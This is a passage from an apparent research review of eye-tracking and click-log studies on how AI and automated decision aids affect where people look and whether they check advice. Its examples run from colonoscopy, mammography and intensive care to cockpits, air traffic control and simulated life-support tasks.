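In a live colonoscopy, current AI draws boxes on the video as the doctor withdraws the instrument and searches the bowel wall. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy*, measured how false boxes affect gaze. Five endoscopists watched 60 short clips, and an eye tracker below the monitor recorded the gaze of nine senior endoscopists during 42 real procedures. The researchers counted a false box as attracting gaze if, within half a second of its appearance, the eye moved steadily towards it for at least a tenth of a second.

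By that rule, 49% of false boxes attracted gaze in the clips and 65% did in the live procedures. Endoscopists then took about a second to look away, although a typical box lasted only 0.03 seconds in the clips and 0.27 seconds in the procedures. Some of these eye movements would have happened without a box, because people searching a screen often look towards any given place by chance. When endoscopists watched the same clips without AI, their gaze at its closest was on average only 26 pixels farther from the same spots, or about half a centimetre on the screen.

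In the live procedures, looking at false boxes took up an estimated 3% of search time. Each procedure had about 19 false boxes, and operators looked at about 13 of them, typically for 1.1 seconds each, which adds up to about 14 seconds in a seven-minute search. The true share is somewhat higher, because the 1.1-second figure excludes looks longer than five seconds. This is a small share of the search, but a polyp could pass unnoticed in those seconds, and Luo and colleagues did not measure missed polyps.

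Endoscopists looked at real lesions in the clips 0.15 seconds sooner with AI. But they always watched the clips with AI second, two weeks after watching them without it, so they may have remembered some of the lesions. This fixed order favours the AI, whereas the fixed order in the chest X-ray study made reading with AI look slower.

Pathology has less evidence of this kind. *PathoGaze1.0* (2025) is a dataset of pathologists' gaze and navigation that could serve as a baseline for testing new tools. *Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy towards AI-at-the-microscope* suggests that tracking pathologists at work could be used, among other things, to measure how AI changes their search patterns.

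### Does experience protect a reader's search?

*The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, by Belde, Kapaj and colleagues, tested whether AI disrupts the routine that radiologists follow across images. Six novices and six experts read 50 chest X-rays before, during and after AI use. The researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of 49 cells and recorded the order in which the eye visited them. To compare two sequences, they counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Turning A-B-C-D into A-C-D, for example, takes one deletion. They adjusted this count for length to get a score, which is low for someone who follows the same route on every image.

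The novices' gaze routes varied more both while they used AI and after it was removed. The experts' routes did not change significantly. Following the AI's marks inevitably adds some variation, because the marks are in different places on each image, and a varied route can still be thorough. But this doesn't explain why the novices' routes stayed varied without the marks. The AI may have had a lasting effect, or the novices may have changed their routine as they gained practice. A group that read three times without AI would help to separate these explanations.

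Results from other studies are less consistent. The colonography marks held inexperienced readers' gaze longer, but in the colonoscopy clips, false boxes attracted the three senior endoscopists slightly more often than the two novices (52% and 43%). Even when AI doesn't change how readers search, it may still influence their judgement.

### Gaze when the AI is wrong

In the Nottingham mammography study, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested readers on an unusually large number of AI errors. They chose 60 cases so that the AI missed the cancer in 14 and marked healthy tissue in another 14. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years of experience, read the cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later.

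On the cancers the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to between five and six. The readers' fixation rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. That is about one fixation fewer over a 30-second reading, which hardly seems enough to explain four or five more missed cancers. In Drew and colleagues' experiments with novices, coverage also barely changed while people missed many more unmarked targets. Many of the Nottingham readers may have looked at the cancer both times and dismissed it the second time because it had no mark. The fixation rate can't show whether they did, because it doesn't record where they looked. The rates are also oddly low (the dentists made more than two fixations per second), so they may leave out much of the readers' looking.

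*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that fixations changed only when the AI was wrong. But readers can't tell while searching whether the AI was right to leave a mammogram unmarked, so a missing mark should have affected their search in both cases. The test set included only six healthy women whom the AI correctly left unmarked, too few to show a small change.

Surprisingly, median specificity on the 14 cases with AI false alarms rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so readers recalled fewer of these healthy women when they used the AI. The software marked every region with a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100 and showed the score. AuntMinnie describes a healthy woman whose three marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without AI, and only two did with it. Readers may have taken the low scores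 as reassurance, in which case these marks were useful advice even though they were counted as errors in the study.

Because the order was fixed, another possible explanation is that the readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round. They would then have caught fewer cancers and recalled fewer healthy women, whatever the AI showed. Their detection rate for correctly marked cancers would help to test this, since a general reluctance to recall should have lowered that rate too.

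Radiologist 2, one of the three chest radiologists, found 8 of the 12 nodules that the AI left unboxed when reading without AI, but only 2 of the same 12 when reading with it. The other two radiologists found slightly more with AI. In the session with AI, Radiologist 2 spent a median of 11.7 seconds on these images, compared with 4.1 seconds on normal images that also had no box. Radiologist 2 had apparently noticed something on the nodule images, studied it and then deferred to the AI, which had not marked it. The evidence is thin, since only eight of the 12 images had usable gaze data, but it fits automation bias better than a search that stopped too soon.

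### Test sets and routine work

Disease was far more common in the Gommers, Nottingham and Matsumoto studies than in routine screening. Two thirds of the women in the Nottingham study had cancer, and two thirds of the chest X-rays in the Matsumoto study contained a nodule. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues, in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, cite earlier eye-tracking work on chest X-rays in which readers who expected more disease studied the images for longer but were no more accurate.

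Enrichment also changes how often a mark is correct. In the chest study, 96 of the 120 boxed images had a correct box. If only 1% of the images had contained a nodule, about 4% of the same simulated AI's boxes would have been correct. Radiologists who saw mostly false boxes would probably learn to look at them briefly or ignore them. One in five images without a box contained a nodule in the study, compared with about one in 800 at the lower rate. The chest radiologists therefore had good reason to search unmarked images, and the study probably understates how much radiologists neglect such images in routine work.

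The Nottingham set was also enriched with AI errors, so its average results are weak evidence of whether AI helps overall. If an AI marked nine cancers in ten, a 32-point drop in readers' detection of the rest would by itself lower total sensitivity by 3.2 points. A rise of only 3.6 points in detection of the marked cancers would offset that. However, readers might rely more on an AI that they had seen make few errors, and the drop on cancers it missed could then be larger.

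Readers in a test also know that their decisions will not affect a patient and that someone is recording their eyes. The recording could make them more thorough, while the lack of consequences could make them recall more women unnecessarily. When reading without AI, the Nottingham readers recalled roughly four in five of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked. Those images were probably difficult, but readers in a test also seem to recall women very readily. Because the same people read with and without AI, such habits partly cancel out in the comparison, unless readers guess that the study is about AI and make a point of checking its advice. Matsumoto and colleagues tried to limit this by telling the radiologists about the eye tracking but not its purpose.

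The live colonoscopies avoid the artificial case mix and involve real patients, although the endoscopists had agreed to the recording. False boxes attracted gaze more often in these procedures than in the clips, so the effect is not confined to tests. But the boxes stayed on the screen eight times as long, which alone could explain the difference.

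## Simulated operations with a separate advice display

A radiologist can usually spend a few more seconds on the image to check a mark, but a pilot on approach or a controller watching two converging aircraft has less time to check advice because the situation keeps changing while they read it. If the advice has its own panel or overlay, each look at it may leave less time for the raw data.

Shares of gaze can exaggerate how much an advice panel competes with the raw data for attention. Suppose a doctor studies a patient's record for 50 seconds and then reads a recommendation for 10 seconds. The record's share of gaze falls from 100% to 83%, although the doctor has looked at it for just as long. The panel draws gaze away from the raw data only if people look at the data for less time than they would have without the panel.

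### Conflict aids in air traffic control

In air traffic control, a conflict occurs when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid for detecting conflicts in simulated traffic. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower workload. In another experiment, the aid was imperfect, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

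A controller could miss such a conflict because they have stopped checking the radar, or because they look at both aircraft but trust the aid over their own judgement. They need a reason to check the radar again in the first case and a reason to doubt the aid in the second.

In *Augmented Visual Feedback*, Eisma, Borst and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly an overlay attracts gaze in a much simpler task. They showed 24 engineering students still images of two converging aircraft, each for 10 seconds, and asked them to press a key if the aircraft would collide. About half the students saw an overlay on one of the aircraft. The overlay, which was always right, drew a red zone, and there was a conflict if the tip of the line showing the aircraft's speed and direction lay inside that zone.

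| Average | No overlay | Overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty rating (0 to 10) | 4.56 | 1.53 |
| Conflicts detected | 79.1% | 93.4% |
| Time to report a conflict | 4.6 s | 2.5 s |
| False alarms | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| Gaze on the aircraft that could have the overlay | 29.4% | 57.1% |
| Gaze on the other aircraft | 25.3% | 13.2% |
| Gaze on the paths to the crossing point | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Gaze on the crossing point | 8.9% | 5.2% |

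All of these differences are statistically significant except those for false alarms and the crossing point. The share of gaze on the aircraft with the overlay rose by 27.7 percentage points, while the combined share on the other aircraft, the paths and the crossing point fell by 23.6. Every image stayed on screen for 10 seconds, so the overlay drew gaze away from the raw data. Students had to look at both aircraft to judge whether the two would collide, so a student who looked only at the one with the overlay could not have checked the overlay's advice.

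Some of this shift may have come too late to affect any decision. Students with the overlay reported conflicts after 2.5 seconds, but the gaze shares seem to cover all 10 seconds. For the other 7.5 seconds they had nothing left to do, and they may have rested their eyes on the red shape. Gaze shares from before the key press would better show whether they neglected the other aircraft.

Students with the overlay still missed 6.6% of conflicts. Eisma and colleagues suggest that some students ran out of time or did not trust the overlay. Many of the false alarms have a clearer cause. Students with the overlay raised roughly 29 false alarms, 21 of them on just six of the 18 images without a conflict. In those six images, the speed line crossed the red zone but its tip lay outside. Students who raised false alarms on these images had probably looked in the right place but misread what they saw,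 so looking at the advice for longer would not necessarily have helped.

### Guidance and mode displays in the cockpit

A flight director more closely resembles advice in real operations. It shows pilots how to pitch and bank the aircraft to stay on the planned path, but the pilots move the controls themselves. In *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 Airbus A320 pilots in a full flight simulator. With the autopilot off, the pilots flew approaches with the flight director and automatic thrust, with the flight director alone, and with neither.

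With the flight director on, the pilot flying looked more at the attitude display, where the guidance appears, and less at the readings that show how far the aircraft is from its path. With automatic thrust on, the pilot also looked less at the speed and engine readings. Pilots use the path, speed and engine readings to check whether the two systems are working properly. However, the systems also reduced average workload ratings, from 86 with neither system to 44 with the flight director alone and 24 with both. Without the systems, five of the 20 pilots had to abandon their approach.

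The gaze of the other pilot, whose job is to monitor the flight, did not change significantly. This pilot does not have to follow the guidance from moment to moment, so has less reason to watch it. A second crew member may therefore keep checking the raw data when the guidance draws the first pilot's attention away from them. Mercier and colleagues did not include faulty guidance, so their study doesn't show whether the monitoring pilot would have noticed an error.

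Pilots pay less attention to displays that only report what the automation is doing. In the Boeing 747-400 experiment that Mumaw and Billman describe, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The pilots watched basic flight readings, such as speed and altitude, much more than the autopilot mode indications. Even when pilots look at a mode display, they may not notice or understand what it shows.

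Making mode changes more noticeable has only partly solved the problem. A green box appears briefly around each new mode, but 30% to 40% of mode changes still go undetected, according to Boeing research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). The same article reports that some pilots misunderstand how the modes work. Such a pilot could notice the box, read the mode correctly and still expect the aircraft to do something else.

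SEEV's expectancy term can explain why pilots watch a flight director more than a mode display. The flight director's guidance moves continuously, and the pilot needs it for the next control input. The mode may stay the same for many minutes, so pilots usually learn nothing new by looking at it. The presence of a separate display therefore does not by itself attract much gaze.

### Support tools that operators barely looked at

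A panel can change where people look even when they hardly use it. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (2015), Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues had 62 students defend a simulated warship. The students selected aircraft on a radar screen, read their details in a list, judged how threatening they were and fired missiles at the hostile ones. About a third had no support tool, another third had a timeline of when each aircraft would reach the ship, and the rest had a table that logged every change on the radar. Neither tool recommended an action, but both had improved people's awareness of the situation in earlier tests.

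In half of the four-minute scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds while students answered questions, and the aircraft kept moving. When the display returned, students without a tool took 2.1 seconds to resume work, compared with 3.0 seconds with the timeline and 2.6 seconds with the table. Students without a tool also destroyed hostile aircraft earlier, although only the difference from the timeline group was significant.

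The table below shows how long students looked at each part of the screen in the 40 seconds after an interruption.

| Average looking time | No tool | Timeline | Table of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the radar | 3.2 s | 9.7 s | 12.2 s |
| Edge of the radar | 10.4 s | 0.9 s | 1.6 s |
| Aircraft details | 11.4 s | 7.9 s | 8.4 s |
| Action buttons | 3.4 s | 3.1 s | 2.7 s |
| Support tool | – | 1.7 s | 1.0 s |

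Students with a tool spent 3.0 to 3.5 seconds less looking at the aircraft details, which they needed to judge threats. This reduction was two to three times as long as the time they spent looking at the tool. The table of changes listed everything that had happened during an interruption, so it should have been most useful just afterward, but students looked at it first after only three of 149 interruptions.

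Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that the tools added to students' workload and caused some attentional tunnelling on the centre of the radar. Students with the table reported a higher mental load than those without a tool. Deciding whether to consult a tool takes some effort, even for someone who usually decides not to. In the first three seconds after an interruption, students with either tool moved their gaze between areas less often (about 1.9 times, compared with 2.7 without a tool).

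The switch from the edge of the radar to its centre is suspiciously complete, though. Just before an interruption, students without a tool were looking at the edge in 118 of 165 cases, while students with the table were looking there in none of 149. Students rarely looked at the table, so it seems unlikely to have changed their habits so much. If making room for the tools moved or shrank the radar, the same eye positions could have fallen into different areas of interest. The tunnelling explanation is therefore uncertain, but the slower return to work does not depend on how the researchers drew these areas.

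### Flood warnings on one of four maps

Weather forecasters routinely compare several sources, which might protect them from relying on a single panel. In *Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting*, Argyle, Gourley and colleagues (2020) studied 18 professional forecasters with an average of 19 years' experience. The forecasters had up to seven minutes to judge flash flood risk from four maps. In some trials they could also see white outlines around areas where rainfall had reached the level associated with flooding. The aid derived these outlines from one map but displayed them on another, so forecasters had to look across the screen to verify them.

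The forecasters made an average of 148 fixations per map when the outlines were available and 123 when they were not, but their total looking time did not rise significantly. They scored about the same on questions about the weather situation, 0.34 with the outlines and 0.33 without.

Argyle and colleagues found no significant change in how forecasters moved their gaze between maps, but their test could not have detected one. Four maps form six pairs, and the researchers calculated each pair's share of all gaze movements. Six shares that add up to 100% always average 16.7%, wherever people look. The test compared these averages, so it was bound to find no difference. The individual shares suggest that forecasters with the outlines compared the radar map slightly less often with the map from which the aid derived its warnings, but the published test does not show whether this effect is reliable.

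### Unsafe recommendations in intensive care

Unlike the overlay, cockpit and warship experiments, an experiment with intensive-care doctors included deliberately wrong advice. Two papers report its results. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) covers the decisions of all 38 doctors, while *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the 19 with usable gaze data.

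Each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room contained a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by an experimenter. The doctors first chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed them an AI's recommended doses, with four kinds of explanation. The experimenters had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe by making the doses extreme.

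Doctors made 37% more fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, an average of 962 compared with 704. They could not have known that a dose was unsafe before reading it, so the extra looking probably began after they noticed something odd. This fits the prediction that wrong advice attracts gaze about as strongly as correct advice until the operator has looked at it.

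The doctors did not look significantly more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues conclude that the doctors did not go back to the clinical data to investigate. But the doctors had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could compare the advice with their own decision from memory. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations from taking effect, compared with 29% of the safe ones. They said they would either stop or seek a second opinion on 92% of the 76 unsafe recommendations.

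Doctors can therefore catch bad advice without looking back at the raw data if they have already viewed the data and decided on a dose. A doctor who saw the recommendation first would have no independent dose to compare it with. The errors in this experiment were also extreme. A doctor relying on memory might find a moderately wrong dose reasonable and need to check the chart again to notice the problem.

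The explanations did not clearly help. Average fixations on them rose from 75 with safe advice to 94 with unsafe advice, but the study was too small to show whether the increase was real. Nagendran and colleagues attribute nearly all of the extra looking to the recommendation itself. But if the figures are averages for each of the four explanations, as they seem to be, explanations account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or almost 30%. The explanations for each patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them more carefully might not have revealed the error. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a good explanation can help doctors reject bad advice.

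### Language-model advice and differences in expertise

A written instruction may take longer to read than a red zone or a pair of doses. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026), 13 participants moved through a grid of rooms to rescue victims whose health declined with every step. In two of their three trials, they could press a key to get directions from a language model in a chat panel and see the victims' health for five seconds. With this help they scored more points and rescued more victims per step, but did not rescue significantly more victims in total.

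The researchers classed participants as "experts" or "novices" by their scores on tests of visual search and of tracking moving objects, not by their experience of rescue work. When the advice was available, the share of gaze on the scene fell by about 18 percentage points among novices but only 7 among experts. The chat panel's share rose by about 9 points among novices and 5 among experts, but that difference between the groups was not significant.

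Novices looked at the scene less, but only half of the lost viewing time went to the chat panel. Some of the rest may have gone to other parts of the screen, or participants may have looked away from the screen while they thought about the instructions. Time spent looking at the warship tools also accounted for only part of the drop in time spent on the raw data.

Oveisi and Manjunatha interpret the experts' pattern as a "verification loop", in which they kept checking the advice against the scene. The experts might also have been looking at the scene to steer, which they had to do whether or not they doubted the advice. The experiment did not test wrong advice, and the language model's help did not improve experts' results significantly more than novices'. Participants also could not check the victims' health directly without asking for help, so looking at the scene could verify only part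 of the aid's information.

The intensive-care experiment compared junior doctors, who had less than five years' experience in intensive care, with senior doctors. Junior doctors stopped unsafe advice slightly less often (79% compared with 83%, not a significant difference) but asked for a second opinion much more often (70% of the time compared with 28%). With these requests included, junior doctors stopped or questioned 94% of the unsafe recommendations and senior doctors 91%. Less experienced people can make up for uncertainty by asking a colleague, which an eye tracker would not record as verification. A colleague can also make things worse, as when the nurse persuaded two junior doctors to accept unsafe advice that they had decided to stop.

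### When the panel takes gaze from the raw data

Operators look less at the raw data when time is limited and they use the displayed advice for their next action. This happened with both the conflict overlay and the flight director. The effect of an unused panel is harder to predict. The warship tools received 4% to 7% of gaze, yet students looked at the aircraft details for about 3 seconds less. A designer who measures only how long people look at the panel could therefore underestimate how much it distracts them.

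People who control their own pace can read the panel in addition to doing their usual search. The dentists, for example, read an AI's list of findings without spending less time on the X-ray. The intensive-care doctors had already finished their assessment when the advice appeared, so reading it could not shorten their first look at the patient. Showing advice late has this advantage, although people under time pressure might shorten that first look if they know advice is coming.

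Operators who look less at the underlying data are not necessarily worse at catching errors. The monitoring pilot may still be watching the readings that the flying pilot neglects, and a doctor may remember enough of the chart to reject a dangerous dose. The danger is greatest when one person has to follow the advice continuously and has formed no independent judgement. A lone pilot following a flight director is in this position, but the cockpit study did not test incorrect guidance.

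## Records of whether operators check the advice

Researchers can use click logs instead of eye tracking to find out whether people check advice. The computer hides each piece of raw data until someone clicks on it, and records what that person opened before accepting the advice. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin used this method in several experiments in which an automated aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Many of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the data they needed to reject it.

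### A life-support system with hidden readings

The Berlin students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, which normally kept oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within range automatically. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an alarm came on and the aid named the fault. The student then chose a repair order. If the order was wrong, the alarm stayed on and the student had to keep controlling the system by hand. Students also recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked on an icon whenever it appeared. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values were hidden until the student clicked on them, and then stayed visible for 10 seconds.

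In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) could work out in advance what a full check required, because each fault produced its own pattern of readings. Simple faults required two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest required two readings and two test adjustments to the system, because two faults looked alike. A student who opened three of the four necessary readings before ordering the repair scored 75%. Moray and Inagaki had asked for a standard of this kind.

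In the first of two experiments, 42 students used the aid for three 40-minute blocks. They opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share did not fall over time. But they opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary. This decline counts as complacency if the students should have checked every useful reading, but only as greater efficiency if the necessary ones were enough.

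The students checked less when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. Students whose aid carried out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis skipped more of the hardest checks than the others, mostly by leaving out the test adjustments.

### The first wrong diagnosis

The experimenters warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students followed. The fault was not especially difficult, since 13 of 14 students working without an aid identified it.

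In the second experiment, first reported in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey), 88 students received a wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct ones. Half of them had already received one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. A smaller experiment with the same task, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey), ended with a wrong diagnosis after 11 correct ones.

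| Experiment | Students who received a wrong diagnosis | Followed it | Followed it after an incomplete check | Followed it after a full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 | about 80% of the 17 | about 20% of the 17 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

The share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis ranged from 12.5% to 74%. Part of this range reflects experience with the aid. In the second experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The students in Bahner and colleagues' study also checked much less thoroughly, opening 60% of the relevant readings, although that figure uses the broader standard.

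Students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had also checked its earlier advice more thoroughly. On the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, they opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for students who later followed the wrong diagnosis.

A longer run of correct advice did not make students more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. After 5 correct diagnoses, 6 of 44 students followed it, and after 20, 5 of 44 did. Trust rose with each block of correct diagnoses among students who had not seen a failure, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not fall significantly. The feedback loop in the integrated model predicts a fall. Two hours may be too short for the loop to take effect, or the instruction to check every diagnosis may have counteracted it.

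The aid still helped overall. When it was right, students with the aid chose the correct repair almost every time, compared with about 91% for students without it. When it was wrong, 57% of students with the aid chose correctly, compared with 93% of those without it. The aid therefore raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 36 when it was wrong. If students kept behaving this way, the aid would prevent more mistakes than it caused as long as it was wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

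### Opening the evidence without using it

People can follow wrong advice because they open none of the raw data, open too little of it, or open all of it but do not use it. The Berlin papers count the first two groups together. In the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, those groups made up 13 of the 29 students who followed the wrong diagnosis. The other 16 had opened everything they needed.

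In the first experiment, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who followed it spent their usual time. The students who caught the error may have spent longer because they had already noticed a problem, since someone who sees a flow rate that doesn't fit the diagnosis will stop to think about it. The finding therefore does not show that the others would have caught the error by looking longer.

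The experimenters stopped the second simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and what these had shown. Of the five students who followed the diagnosis after a full check, one reported the contradictory readings correctly but could not clearly explain the decision. The other four could not correctly report what they had seen. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had gaps in their recall.

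Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". The students might also have read the value correctly and misremembered it after committing to the diagnosis. No eye tracker was used, so they might instead have clicked and then looked at something else. In the Boeing 747-400 experiment, an eye tracker recorded nine pilots looking at the wrong mode and doing nothing, which rules out that last possibility for those pilots.

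A look at the raw data shows that a person had the chance to catch an error, but not that they tested the advice. If the 16 students looked at what they opened, researchers using an eye tracker would have counted them as verifying the advice, and they were more than half of those who followed it. To show that a person tested the advice, researchers also need cases in which the advice is wrong and a record of what the person then decided.

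### Checking while the aid is silent

Click logs can also show whether people check when the aid reports nothing. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the aid failed to report two faults. Half of the students had seen such failures in training, and the other half had only heard that the aid could fail. While the system was running normally, the students who had seen failures opened 19 readings a minute, and the others opened 14. When the aid first missed a fault, 18% of the students who had seen failures overlooked it too, compared with 80% of the others. At the second miss, the figures were 18% and 22%, so the others seem to have learned to check after one failure.

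Students who had seen the aid miss problems did not check its diagnoses any more carefully. They apparently decided separately whether to trust the aid when it gave no diagnosis and when it gave one, as Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance suggests. By contrast, the participants who supervised three displays of unequal quality looked at all three about equally. People may find it easier to learn how an aid fails than which of several similar aids fails most often.

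### Prescribing with a drug reference at hand

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested both kinds of failure on 120 medical students in their last two years of training. The students prescribed drugs for nine invented patients, and each patient's list contained one drug that would harm that patient. In three cases the software gave an alert for the harmful drug, and in three it gave no alerts. In the other three it missed the harmful drug and gave an alert for a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time with one click. The experimenters told them to double-check the alerts and to follow the reference if the two conflicted.

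| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the harmful drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Opened the reference at least once (interrupted cases) | 70% | 82% | 97% |

Lyell and colleagues report the first two rows directly. The third is an inference from the interruptions in their study. In one case of each kind, a dose calculation popped up while the student was viewing drug information, so every student who got the calculation must have opened the drug reference. The calculation appeared for 84 of the 120 students without alerts, 98 with correct alerts and 116 with wrong ones. These are minimum figures, and they do not show how many times students opened the reference or which drugs they looked up.

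Students consulted the reference most in the cases where they made the most mistakes, probably because each alert linked directly to the entry for its drug. Yet of the 116 students who opened the reference in a case with wrong alerts, 69 still left out the safe drug and 92 prescribed the harmful one. Some may have looked up a different drug, and others may have read the right entry but deferred to the alert. Students who overrode a false alert often gave the reference as their reason, so using it could correct the error.

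Missing alerts may not fully explain why students missed more harmful drugs when the alerts were wrong. Each of these cases also contained a false alert, and a student who had removed the drug it named may have felt that the problem was solved. A case with a missing alert and no false one would separate the two effects. Students made these mistakes even in the six cases without an interruption, when prescribing was their only task. In the 1993 flight simulation, people caught nearly every failure when they only had to monitor. However, a pointer out of range is easy to see, whereas a student has to know or look up that two drugs interact.

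### Asking an AI about a video

A full check took a few clicks in these experiments, but it could take minutes in the study by Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. They had 917 people from the United States and Britain answer nine questions each about news and history videos. Some participants had only the videos, and the others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For some participants, the assistant switched to giving plausible wrong answers for the last three questions. The researchers counted the segment relevant to a question as watched if a participant had played more than half of it.

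Participants who had only the videos watched the relevant segment before 75% of their answers. With an AI assistant available, participants relied on the segment alone for 26% of answers and on the assistant alone, without opening a video, for 42%. When the assistant was right, their accuracy was only 5 to 8 percentage points lower if they had not watched the segment, compared with 30 to 37 points lower without an assistant.

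When the assistant turned deceptive, participants gave 45% of their answers about short videos and 60% of their answers about long ones without watching the relevant segment. Only about a fifth of those answers were correct. Some people became suspicious. For short videos, participants asked the AI and then checked the video for 15.7% of answers with the deceptive assistant, compared with 7.9% with the helpful one. For long videos, the shares were 13.8% and 9.9%. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, deceptive or absent.

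Participants who had watched the segment did much better. With the deceptive assistant, they were only 9 points less accurate than participants without an assistant on short videos, and 5 points less accurate on long ones. These small gaps may exaggerate how well watching protects people, because some of those who watched never asked the assistant and so never received its wrong answer. To measure how often people reject a false answer after seeing the evidence against it, Møller and colleagues would have to count only participants who watched the segment and received the wrong answer.

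### Evidence beside an AI's verdict

When the evidence is short and already on the page, most people open it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two boxes to read the documents behind each verdict. They had five minutes per claim to choose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

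In earlier work that Warren and colleagues cite, participants clicked links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Opening a box is easier than following a link, which probably explains part of the difference, as the rule for when checking is worthwhile would predict. The task also encouraged checking, because it asked people to judge whether the AI's verdict was good enough to use.

Two of the three groups also got a written explanation that quoted or summarised the documents. In these groups, 55% and 57% of participants opened every document, compared with 83% in the group without an explanation. Their decisions do not seem to have been worse. They accepted 32% and 39% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 36% in the group without an explanation, and these differences were not significant. A good summary can apparently replace some checking of the originals, but an explanation that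 misquoted its sources might harm people who had stopped opening them.

Nearly everyone opened some evidence, but participants reported basing their decision on it for only 68% of claims. The figure for the AI's explanations was 52%, or about 60% in the two groups that got real ones. Self-reports are a poor guide to where people looked and may be no better as a guide to what influenced them. People who trusted the AI more reported using the evidence less, much as people who trusted the automated gauge task more looked at it less.

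### What clicks miss and what gaze misses

Click logs are most reliable for showing what people did not check. A student who never opened the nitrogen reading cannot have seen it during the check, whereas a pilot may notice an airspeed tape in peripheral vision without ever fixating on it. Clicks also identify exactly which reading a person opened, without the calibration error of eye tracking. Click logging needs no special equipment, so Møller and colleagues could study hundreds of people over the internet.

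But the log records nothing more once the student opens the data. It doesn't show whether the student read the number, glanced back at it or looked away, and a video can play with no one watching. An eye tracker can record all of this, as well as checks that require no click. The dentists moved their gaze between the AI's list and the X-ray hundreds of times, and a click log would have missed all of those movements. Researchers also couldn't hide a mammogram behind clicks without destroying the search they wanted to study.

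Hiding the data also changes how people check it. A covered pointer can't attract attention by moving, and every look requires a click. People may therefore check less than they would on an open display, or they may check more deliberately because they have to decide what to open. Recording gaze during the life-support task would show whether the students who opened the contradictory readings looked at them. Researchers would still need to ask those who looked what the readings had shown, and they can ask only once or twice before students start memorising readings for the next question.

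## Accidents, routine records and recordings from real use

Apart from the live colonoscopies, researchers have rarely recorded where people look while they use a decision aid in real work. Most field evidence is indirect. Accident investigators infer what a crew overlooked, and screening programmes count the cancers that radiologists find without recording how they searched. Researchers have recorded drivers' gaze on ordinary roads, but the systems in those cars control the vehicle instead of giving advice.

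### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt. The officers thought the ship was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes to Boston.

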